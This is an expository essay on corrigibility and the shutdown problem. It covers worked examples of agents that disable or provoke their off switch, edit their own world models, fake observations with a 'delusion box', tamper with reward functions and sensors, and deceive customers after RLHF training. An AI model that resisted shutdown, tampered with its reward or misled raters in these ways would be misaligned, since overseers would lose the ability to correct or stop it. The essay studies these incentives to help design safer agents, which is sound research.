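# Corrigibility and forecast manipulation in AI objectives

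## Scoring what happens and scoring what is predicted

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Theorists write the goal as an objective, a rule that scores the agent's conduct, and assume that the agent tries to maximise that score. The simplest objectives depend on the realised outcome, which is what happens after the agent acts. Others base some or all of the score on a forecast of what will happen, made by a person, another machine or the agent itself. Several proposals for agents that people can safely correct and switch off use forecasts in this way. This is risky because an agent may find it easier to change the forecast than to change what actually happens.

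*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction, and defined it broadly. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds only successors that are also corrigible. Under a narrower definition that is easier to check against an objective, an agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent or evade shutdown or correction sent through the proper channel. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) turns this narrower definition into a formal test. The test compares the agent's best actions in the world as it is with its best actions in a world where its goal would survive every properly sent correction. If the two sets of actions ever differ, the prospect of correction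 was influencing the agent's choices, and the goal fails the test.

Most of the theory deals with a small case, the shutdown problem: designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its off button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its work competently.

The score in these models is usually a utility, a number representing how much the agent prefers an outcome. Agents rarely know what an action will lead to, so they compare actions by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the 2015 paper, explains this with casino bets. A bet that pays $100 with probability one in six and $10 otherwise is worth $25 on average. If the chance of winning $100 rises to one half, the bet is worth $55. A gambler who maximises expected winnings would pay any amount under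 $30 to swap the first bet for the second. An agent that can achieve more while running has the same kind of reason to spend resources on keeping its shutdown button unpressed.

### Choosing by a forecast and being scored by one

An expected utility is a forecast, so every agent that maximizes expected utility uses forecasts, but that alone gives it no reason to distort them. For example, suppose an agent runs a farm and its objective is the tonnage of wheat in the barn at the end of the summer. In spring it forecasts the harvest under each planting plan and adopts the plan with the highest forecast. If distorted forecasts lead it to choose a worse plan, it ends up with less wheat and a lower score.

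Now suppose the score is the harvest forecast that an inspector issues in June, and the wheat in the barn no longer counts. The inspector's number is a scored forecast, meaning a prediction that is itself part of the objective. Good farming still improves the score because it tends to raise the forecast. Watering only the field beside the road also raises the forecast, if that is the field the inspector will see. This second kind of conduct is forecast manipulation, which means acting to change a scored forecast, or the event it is conditional on, without improving the outcome it is about.

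Let $Y$ be the harvest, $a$ the agent's action and $F$ the June forecast of $Y$. The first agent picks $a$ to maximise $E[Y \mid a]$, the harvest it expects given the action. The second picks $a$ to maximise $E[F \mid a]$, the forecast it expects given the action. The main question is when these two expressions rank actions in the same order.

Developers already train chatbots in a way that resembles the second farm. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who rates advice before living with its consequences is in effect predicting those consequences. They trained a language model, Llama-2-7B, as a shopping assistant that could see a full table of product features, which the customer could not see. Utility was −1 for a product that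 failed the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing, and it reached 1 for the cheapest product that met the requirement.

When raters scored the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. When raters saw a simulated result of the purchase before scoring, satisfaction and utility rose together. A larger language model played the customers and the raters in training, so these results are better evidence about the incentive to mislead customers than about how easily real shoppers are misled. However, a separate study with human participants also favoured ratings made with hindsight.

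### Whose forecast, fixed when, conditional on what

Designs that score a forecast can look alike but give opposite incentives. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whose forecast enters the score, when that forecast becomes fixed, and what it is conditional on.

Hudson also proposes a way to make an agent corrigible, which rewards it according to its own prediction of value. In a practical system, this prediction would come from the critic, the part of a learning system that predicts future reward. A related method, Myopic Optimization with Non-Myopic Approval, uses a human's prediction of value instead. The agent's prediction can draw on everything the agent knows, whereas a human's knowledge has gaps.

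Such gaps can matter even when nobody is deceived. Annie Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a model by Bengt Holmström in which a worker's pay equals a manager's estimate of the worker's ability. The manager sees only performance, which is the sum of ability, effort and noise. In equilibrium, the manager guesses the effort correctly and subtracts it. The worker still has to make that effort, because otherwise the manager would subtract too much and underestimate the worker's ability.

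The casino guide illustrates why the timing of a forecast matters. An attendant tosses a coin, covers it with a cloth, and puts $100 in a blue box if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. You will get the blue box unless someone presses a button, in which case you will get a red one. The attendant wants you not to care about the button, so he puts $50 in the red box, which is what the blue box is worth on average. Then he lifts the cloth. If the coin shows tails, you want the button pressed; if it shows heads, you will pay to stop anyone from pressing it. The $50 forecast was correct when he made it, but fixing it before the coin was revealed gave you a reason to care about the button.

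Late forecasts are not always safer. Hudson deliberately fixes the forecast early. The agent receives its reward after it selects an action but before it carries the action out, so any effect the action has on the predictor comes too late to change the reward.

A predicted value depends on the condition attached to it, which is easy to overlook. "The expected harvest" differs from "the expected harvest if the dam holds", and a farmer with some control over the dam can affect the second in odd ways. In Hudson's design, the prediction is conditional on the agent refusing corrections, and the agent receives that predicted value whether or not it refuses. Refusing therefore earns nothing extra, so a small bonus for accepting is enough to make the agent prefer to accept. Other designs condition on the shutdown button staying unpressed, or only on what has been observed so far.

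### Why honest learning brings no expected gain

One might think that an agent scored on a forecast would always have reason to interfere with it, if only by choosing which evidence comes to light. Under fairly ordinary conditions it has none. Suppose that the score will be tomorrow's forecast of some quantity and that today's forecast is 50. The agent can run a test that will move the forecast to 90 or to 10 with equal chance. Before the result is in, the expected forecast is

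$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 90 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 50.$$

On average, neither running the test nor avoiding it gains anything. This holds even when good and bad news are not equally likely. If a test has an 80 per cent chance of raising the forecast slightly, from 50 to 60, the other 20 per cent must be the chance of a fall to 10, which keeps the average at 50. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes how a low probability of strong evidence in one direction balances a high probability of weak evidence in the other.

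The general statement is the law of iterated expectations. For any quantity $Y$ and any evidence $X$,

$$E\big[E[Y \mid X]\big] = E[Y].$$

The inner expectation is the forecast after seeing the evidence, and the outer one averages over the possible evidence. Liang's intuition is that if you expected more information to change your mind in a particular direction, you should have changed it already. Because the equation holds for every $X$, an agent cannot raise its forecast on average by choosing its tests cleverly. Nor can it gain by stopping when the forecast is high, because once the forecast has reached 90, the next piece of honestly gathered evidence leaves it at 90 on average.

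Information can still be valuable to an agent that chooses by its forecasts. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares choosing an act now with choosing after a free experiment. The expected payoff of waiting is never lower, because the agent can pick the best act for each result. Suppose the 50 is the forecast for a wheat crop, and barley would bring a certain 40. Without a test, the farmer plants wheat and expects 50. With the test, the farmer plants wheat on a reading of 90 and barley on a reading of 10, and expects $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 90 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 40 = 65$. The test raises the expected harvest itself by 15 because it improves the choice of crop. The same test is worth nothing to an agent already committed to wheat, however much the forecast moves.

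In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turn the same property into a design requirement for agents that learn their objective as they go. They call a learning process "unriggable" if no action can shift its expected result. In their example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends, where banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child expects 5.5 whichever parent it asks. If the child knows that its mother will answer banker and its father doctor, it learns nothing by asking and chooses its mother to get the 10.

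They also show that an agent can still manipulate its reward when the average is fixed. In their chess example, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns its point when its opponent wins. White's victory is still rewarded half of the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

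### Where a gain can come from

The calculation with 90 and 10 relied on four assumptions: the forecast changes only in response to honest evidence, the agent does not influence the condition attached to the forecast, the score rises linearly with the forecast, and the forecaster knows as much as the agent. Any of these can fail, and each failure gives the agent a way to raise its expected score without improving the outcome.

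- Corrupted beliefs: the agent changes the forecast by some route other than evidence, such as editing the memory or the program that produces it. An honest forecast can stand at 50 while the agent knows that it will read 90 after the edit.
- A condition tied to luck: if the forecast is conditional on an event that the agent can influence, the agent can arrange for that event to coincide with good fortune. The conditional forecast rises and good outcomes become no likelier, a trick that Soares and colleagues call managing the news.
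- A score that is not linear in the forecast: a bonus for any forecast above 80 pays nothing at 50, and pays half the time once a test can move the forecast to 90 or 10. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who may benefit in this way from supplying honest evidence, because the judge's decision is not linear in her belief about guilt.
- A forecaster who knows less than the agent: the agent can show the good and conceal the bad. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works through examples in which human evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, and in which training on their judgements favours hiding bad luck and paying to reveal good luck.

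A score that curves the other way gives the agent a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the bonus is replaced with a penalty for any forecast below 20. If the forecast is now 50, the agent would rather nobody ran the test, because the result could push the forecast below 20. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, describes a similar case, in which a politician can commission a public experiment to influence a bureaucrat. When the two share starting beliefs, no experiment helps the politician.

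They then let the agent and the forecaster start with different beliefs, and this disagreement has much the same effect as the forecaster's ignorance. In the earlier example, a test moves the forecast from 50 to either 90 or 10, and the forecaster thinks the two results equally likely. If the agent instead thinks the good result has a 90 per cent chance, it expects the forecast to average $0.9\cdot 90 + 0.1\cdot 10 = 82$, so an honest test looks to the agent like a gain of 32.

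## The outcome maximiser and the shutdown button

An agent whose score depends on realised outcomes gains nothing by distorting forecasts, but it often gains by interfering with its own off button. Suppose its task is worth 100 if it finishes and 0 if someone switches it off first. The agent expects its operators to press the button with probability one half. It can disable the button beforehand, at a cost of 10 in time and materials. Its two options are worth

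$$\text{leave: } 0.5\cdot 100 + 0.5\cdot 0 = 50, \qquad \text{disable: } 100 - 10 = 90,$$

so a maximiser disables the button. It needs no drive to survive for this. It only has to notice that it finishes fewer tasks when switched off.

If a task is worth $V$, the chance of shutdown is $p$, and disabling the button lowers the value of the outcome by $c$, the agent does better by disabling it whenever $c < pV$. The agent above would give up as much as 50 to do so. If it put the chance of shutdown at 5 per cent, leaving the button alone would be worth 95, which is more than it would get by disabling it. So the argument does not imply that every agent resists every button. An agent has reason to resist when the task is worth a lot to it and people are likely to want to stop it, and those are the cases for which people install the button.

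### Five requirements and a payment that is hard to set

Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who have written a utility function for ordinary work and suspect that it contains mistakes. They want to build an objective around it that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
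4. It builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises the ordinary utility function.

The obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down, but a reward that is too low or too high gives it a reason to interfere with the button. If the reward is $k$ and the other numbers stay the same, leaving the button alone is worth $50 + k/2$ and disabling it is still worth 90, so the agent disables it whenever $k$ is below 80. Suppose the agent can also guarantee a press, say by alarming its operators, again at a loss of 10. Doing so is worth $k - 10$, which is more than leaving the button alone whenever $k$ is above 120. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their general model: if the reward is low enough, the agent prefers to prevent the press even at some loss of utility, and if it is high enough, the agent prefers to cause one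 even at some loss. They worry especially about rewards that are too high, because the agent might then do deliberate harm to make its programmers press the button.

The agent leaves the button alone when its compensation is between 80 and 120, but only because it would lose 10 by interfering. If it would lose only 1, the safe range would shrink to between 98 and 102. Safe compensation therefore has to track what the agent could expect from carrying on, which changes with every task and every piece of news. Utility indifference, the family of designs that use such a compensation term, takes that expected value from a forecast.

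### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that weaken the hope that an agent would behave better if it had looser preferences instead of numerical utilities. The agent in the paper has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, including past ones, and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. At some point the agent chooses between three actions, Leave, Prevent and Cause, which differ only in how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed.

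The First Theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** if two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button, it is indifferent between them.
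- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble between them with a higher chance of X.

Such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the lottery it expects with the button unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the lottery it expects after a press. The idea behind the proof is that the three actions lead to the same two lotteries with different probabilities, so the agent picks the action that makes its preferred lottery most likely.

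This result does not apply to an agent that has no preference between continuing to run and shutting down. The Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference must be rare. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Under these conditions, if the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers to Y anything it prefers to X, and anything it finds worse than X it also finds worse than Y.

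Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Among short trajectories it prefers five facts to four, four to three and so on down to zero, and it ranks long trajectories the same way. Suppose it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with five. Then it must prefer a short trajectory with four facts to the long one with five, and the short one with three to a long one with four. So each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, at most 6 can be ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent cares how long it runs. An agent that cared less about the number of facts could have more ties, but it would also be worse at discovering facts.

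The First Theorem assumes that interference takes no resources, whereas the Third Theorem covers the more realistic case where the agent has to use time and energy on it. The Third Theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and represents the agent's success at each step with a number, its utility. It adds Pareto Indifference, which means that two trajectories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the button is pressed at the same time. It also assumes that the agent is patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less utility now for more later. Thornley concludes that, wherever the agent is patient, it will give up some utility early either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one, and that it will give up more the more patient it is.

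In Thornley's example, the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It is also indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after one more step with no discoveries. It therefore prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down. So it will give up resources that could have found 50 facts today to keep the button unpressed for another step. An agent unwilling to make that trade would also be unwilling to put resources into anything that takes time to produce results.

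The theorems depend very little on utility over outcomes. The first two use no numerical utilities, and their trajectories can include everything the agent does. Two assumptions, however, make the agent focus on results. Pareto Indifference makes it ignore everything except its success at each step and the time of shutdown. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes it ignore the attempt to interfere and consider only what follows. Thornley calls this second assumption a natural one to give up, though he doubts that doing so would be enough. His own design gives up Completeness.

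### Scoring the expected outcome

An outcome maximiser protects itself because it has to keep running to get its score. Scoring it on the expected outcome before anyone can press the shutdown button does not change its choice if the forecast accounts for possible shutdown. The forecast is 50 if the agent leaves the button alone and 90 if it disables the button, so it still disables the button.

The same holds for any task, cost and chance of shutdown. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $a$ the agent's action and $X$ whatever evidence the forecaster has by the time of the forecast. The score is $F = E[Y \mid a, X]$, and by the law of iterated expectations

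$$E[F \mid a] = E\big[E[Y \mid a, X] \mid a\big] = E[Y \mid a].$$

Assuming honest evidence and shared beliefs again, every action has the same expected score as before, so the agent ranks its actions in the same order. If the agent can also corrupt the forecast, it has another way to raise its score and still no reason to leave the button alone. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent chooses its first action by expected utility, averaging over whether the button will be pressed. Thornley's lotteries are also the agent's own expectations. Both sets of theorems therefore apply to expected outcomes without modification.

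The agent's reason for disabling the button does change. The outcome maximiser values a disabled button only as a means of finishing its work. For the agent rewarded on a forecast, disabling the button itself raises the score, before any work begins. Thornley considers making agents impatient as a safeguard, since an agent that cares only about today's score would not give up 10 points today to protect a reward next week. But if its designers reward that agent today for a forecast of next week's result, it will disable the button today.

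The comparison shifts only when the forecast is conditional on something else.

| What enters the score | Leave the button | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Realised outcome, on average | 50 | 90 |
| Forecast that allows for shutdown | 50 | 90 |
| Forecast conditional on the button staying unpressed | 100 | 90 |

In the last row the agent keeps its 10 because the forecast excludes shutdown. This is why a conditional forecast is attractive. But an agent with some influence over the button press can raise its forecast by arranging for the button to be pressed when its prospects are poor.

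### Preferences about how things happen

Another reply accepts the arithmetic but objects that the argument covers only agents that care solely about how things end up. People also care about how they get there, which is why someone may refuse to cheat in an exam they badly want to pass. Wanting humans to control a machine seems to be a preference of this sort. If an agent only needs its operators to be in control at the end, it can lock them out, do as it likes, and then give control back.

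A designer could instead have the agent score each plan on both how well the task goes and how far people remain in control throughout. The Monday lockout would score badly on control. So would a plan in which the agent rewrites itself to stop caring about human control, because the agent would judge that plan by its current preferences. This scoring would not prevent the agent from planning far ahead or inventing things.

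The weight on control still has to be large enough. If the agent subtracts 60 from any plan that takes control away from its operators, the value of disabling the button falls from 90 to 30, and the agent prefers to leave it alone at 50. But if the task is worth 1,000, leaving the button alone is worth 500, while disabling it is worth $990 - 60 = 930$. The penalty has to exceed $pV - c$, which is 490 here, and the designer may not know in advance how valuable the agent's best opportunity will be.

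Thornley raises this difficulty about trained aversions and adds that they may be too narrow. Trainers can penalise an agent for blocking access to the button, but it could still build a decoy button, offer misleading arguments, make threats or enlist another agent. Penalising each method in turn might produce a general aversion to interference or an aversion only to the methods on the list. Thornley argues that nobody can yet tell which of these a trained system has acquired. Soares and colleagues object to penalties in principle. They argue that a penalty gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of manipulation, and that it is unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if people expect the search to fail.

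Allowing preferences over histories does not avoid the theorems' conclusions either. The utility function used by Soares and colleagues already depends on the first action, the observation and the final action, which together make up the whole history in their model. Designers need a particular preference over histories, and a small example shows why it is hard to find.

An agent has ten moves, and its reward depends only on which of three rooms it ends in. Its operators are about to redirect it to room A, but if it disables correction first, it can go to any room. Accepting correction is optimal only when A is the best room. If the three rooms have different rewards, A is best in one third of the ways of assigning those rewards. With ten rooms, the fraction is one tenth. Even when A is best, the agent does just as well by disabling correction and walking to A. These fractions don't measure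 how likely a designer is to pick each reward, but they show how much the agent's cooperation depends on its already agreeing with the correction.

The reward can also depend on the history, by counting whether the agent accepted correction. If the designer ranks every corrected ending above every uncorrected one, the agent will accept redirection to any room. But if its operators do not plan to correct it, it will try to make them do so. Rewarding histories in which the agent shuts down after the button is pressed, or keeps running when it is not, has a similar flaw, because the agent can earn the reward either way and still has reason to steer people towards the history it prefers. People want an agent that would stop if they decided to stop it, even on the many occasions when they do not. This requirement concerns what would happen in other circumstances, so it is difficult to express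 by ranking individual histories.

### An agent unsure of what people want

The calculation of 50 against 90 also assumes that the agent knows what its task is worth. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in a model called the off-switch game. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. It can take an action at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human approve or reject it. Rejection has the same effect as switching the robot off.

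Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, goes through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot assistant is considering an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The robot thinks that her utility from the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice likes the hotel, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is worth

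$$0.6\cdot 30 + 0.4\cdot 0 = 18.$$

The extra 8 comes from bookings that Alice would have disliked. Pressing the button here stops the agent from doing something it would regret, whereas in the original shutdown argument it destroyed something the agent valued.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally, provided the human approves exactly when the action does her no harm. Asking is then at least as good as the robot's best alternative, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt. The reasoning is similar to that for the free test that helped the farmer choose between wheat and barley.

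The result needs the robot to trust Alice's answer, and a confident robot needs to trust it almost completely. Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that the robot is 90 per cent sure that she will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth $0.9\cdot 45 = 40.5$. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ the answer is misleading, because the line is bad or because Alice is deceiving herself. The value of asking becomes

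$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 45 + 0.1\,\varepsilon\cdot(-5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

which drops below 40 once $\varepsilon$ passes about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation for the less confident robot gives $18 - 26\varepsilon$, so it would go on asking until almost a third of answers were misleading. A robot that learns Alice's tastes well therefore has less and less reason to let her overrule it.

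Such a robot may still use Alice's opinion as evidence, but Neth stresses that learning from someone differs from deferring to them. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the confident robot still gives the hotel about a one in three chance of suiting Alice after she says no. Her possible gain is much larger than her possible loss, so booking is worth about 11 on average. If the robot were left to weigh the evidence for itself, it would take her refusal into account and still book the room.

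Some agents would not value the answer. Neth points out that an agent can have reason to avoid free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases or is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly. He thinks advanced agents will have that doubt, because exact updating is intractable in general and any physical mechanism can fail. He also mentions, but sets aside, the difficulty that the robot's proposal might change what Alice wants, which could give the robot a reason to shift her preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

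Uncertainty also helps only if it covers the mistake that people want to correct. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent tasked with maximising the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and want evidence about that. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is certain how to interpret what it learns.

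### Safety terms ranked above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward function can do everything that Soares and colleagues ask. He considers agents that maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In their environments, a shutdown action brings zero reward for ever, and a rewiring action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The environments also contain catastrophes that people dread but that the reward function scores as slightly positive.

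In his proof, shutdown is worth 0, so the agent avoids it whenever it expects a positive reward from carrying on. Rewiring itself earns more reward than any honest course of action, so the agent does it when it can. If the agent can reach a valuable enough resource only through a catastrophe, it accepts the catastrophe. The shutdown step repeats the argument of 50 against 90 in different notation. The rewiring step applies only to an agent that counts the altered reward as a gain, so it doesn't apply to the farming agent whose score is the wheat in its barn, which would get no more wheat by rewiring itself.

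Nayebi's remedy is to add up five separate terms, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ that make the safety terms outweigh the task:

1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access penalises any change in the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
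4. Low impact penalises actions that alter a range of other measures, such as whether people can still reach the switch.
5. The task term is ordinary usefulness, which stays between $-B$ and $B$.

If $B$ is 100 and any avoidable impact incurs the full penalty of 1, the weights 430, 230, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy his conditions. In the running example, disabling the button gains 40 on the task and loses 860 on deference. A task worth 1,000 would need larger weights, so the designer must know the bound in advance to set them. Ruling out small impacts requires a much larger weight on low impact, which must exceed 20,000 if the smallest impact that matters incurs a penalty of 0.01.

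Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells no lies and has the least possible impact, and only then pursues the task. This holds however much the human knows. In the off-switch game, by contrast, Nayebi reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can weaken the robot's incentive to wait.

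The guarantee has a practical drawback, since the agent asks permission for everything. It also does not ensure that the human gives permission wisely. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who always says yes to an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1. The agent is fully corrigible, but the result is still worse than switching it off. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human refuses whenever refusal is better.

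The agent also retains some interest in what the human decides, because once it has satisfied the safety terms, it picks the truthful message with the best expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and he relies on the low-impact term to limit the damage. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds measures of whether the surroundings could still switch the agent off and whether the agent's values remain unchanged. A true but one-sided case for approval would seem to change neither measure.

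A trained system would have to learn these terms from data and would make errors. Nayebi's bound on the probability of a safety failure grows in proportion to the errors and shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. The weights above only just meet his conditions, and with them the bound on failure is 93 per cent if the agent misjudges its total score by as little as 1. Wider gaps help only if the errors do not grow with them, and the weight on the deference term multiplies any error in that term by 430.

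Repeated rounds are harder still, because Nayebi's theorem for them requires each safety margin to exceed the most that the agent could gain or lose in all later rounds together. That amount depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, the value the agent places on reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. He notes that when $\gamma$ is one half or more, raising the weight on deference cannot satisfy the requirement, and he suggests capping rewards instead. Without a cap, his conditions taken together are stricter and require $\gamma$ to be below one ninth. The margin for low impact is smaller than $\alpha_4$, but the four safety weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$, so the later rounds can swing the score by more than $8\alpha_4\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $\alpha_4$ once $\gamma$ reaches one ninth. An agent that discounts the future steeply enough to meet this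 limit would be of little use for the patient work that Thornley has in mind.

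## The agent scored on its own later forecast

Scoring an agent on an honest forecast leaves its choices unchanged, because honest evidence cannot raise the forecast on average. But an agent that can alter its own beliefs can raise the forecast without evidence. Suppose it is about to start a project with an expected value of 50. It can also edit its world model, the part that predicts the results of its actions, so that the model predicts 100 from then on. The edit uses time and materials worth 10 and does not improve the project.

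If the agent's score is the value it will predict after acting, editing the model scores 100 and leaving it alone scores 50, so the agent edits. If the agent scores each option by its present forecast of the real outcome, editing scores $50 - 10 = 40$, so it leaves the model alone. In both cases, the agent correctly predicts before acting that the edited model would predict 100 and that the project would really be worth 40.

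If $F$ is the later forecast and $Y$ is the real outcome, the first objective is $E[F \mid a]$ and the second is $E[Y \mid a]$. The two are equal when the forecast is honest, but the edit sets $F$ to 100 regardless of the evidence.

The later forecast also leaves out any setback the edit causes the project. An edit that ruined the whole project would still score 100, and the agent would prefer it to an unedited forecast of 50. An agent that goes by its present forecast rejects any edit that would set the project back. If later decisions depend on the model, this agent also counts the harm that false predictions would do to those decisions.

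### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined agents that falsify their observations rather than their beliefs. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box, which runs the program on the observation the world returns. The agents are idealised learners that assign a probability to every computable world, then rule out the worlds that conflict with their experience. Ring and Orseau compare four such agents and give arguments, not always full proofs, for which would use the box.

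The reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a 1 every time. It does this by the time it puts the chance that the box exists above $1/(2-\bar{r})$, where $\bar{r}$ is the reward it expects without the box. For an expected reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeker earns a single point when its observations match a goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. If the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, the agent fakes it once it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to feed itself an easily predicted sequence.

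Only the knowledge-seeker, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it cannot learn about the outside world from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. However, an agent that wants only to learn has no reason of its own to do useful work for people, such as growing wheat.

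The prediction-seeker shows a risk of relying on accuracy scores to keep forecasts honest. An agent scored this way can still make its observations easier to predict.

An agent whose score is its own later forecast would gain nothing from the box alone. It knows that it programmed the box, so a picture of ripe wheat is no evidence about the field and doesn't change its forecast. To raise its score, it would also have to erase its memory of programming the box, or edit its model directly. The reinforcement learner doesn't need to do either, because a reward of 1 counts whether or not the learner believes it earned it.

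### Three places to tamper with a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program computes the reward from sensor input, and feedback from people may train that program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the program, the feedback and the sensors. They illustrate all three in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and earns 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock in the goal area.

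- Tampering with the reward function: the values of rocks and diamonds are settings on two tiles, and stepping on a tile reverses its sign. The agent earns most by reversing the sign for rocks and filling the goal area with both.
- Tampering with the feedback: the agent starts without knowing the signs. It can ask an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. It usually earns more by asking the fool.
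- Tampering with the inputs: the reward function sees only the tiles around the agent, through a camera. The agent can tape pictures of diamonds over the view and walk to the goal area. Since it also sees through the camera, it does well to memorise the route first.

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which of these an agent has reason to do. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what, and those leading into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

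An agent can have reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If every path from that thing to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

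In a diagram of the project from the start of this section, scoring the agent on its later forecast creates a path from its action to the edited model to the score, bypassing the project. If the score is instead the present forecast of the outcome, every path from the action to the score goes through the project. The later model then matters only because the agent will use it to make decisions, and a model that always forecasts 100 makes those decisions worse.

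### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing an agent that could rewrite any part of its own program, including its goal. The agent predicts what will happen under each plan and scores the prediction with the reward function it has now. If $S_k$ is the state of the world at a later time $k$, $\theta_k$ the setting of the reward function at that time and $\theta_t$ the setting at the present time $t$, a standard agent and a repaired one maximise, respectively,

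$$\sum_k R(S_k;\theta_k) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k R(S_k;\theta_t).$$

Suppose one plan delivers a diamond, and another changes the value of each rock from −1 to 1 and delivers a diamond and three rocks. If only the final state counts, the standard agent values the tampering plan at $1+3=4$ and the honest plan at 1. Under the present settings, the tampering plan is worth $1-3=-2$.

The repaired agent must be able to evaluate its reward function on situations it has not reached. Planning with a model of past rewards is not enough, because an agent that has wandered over the tile and then received reward for rocks may learn to predict high reward from stepping on the tile, and will plan to do so again.

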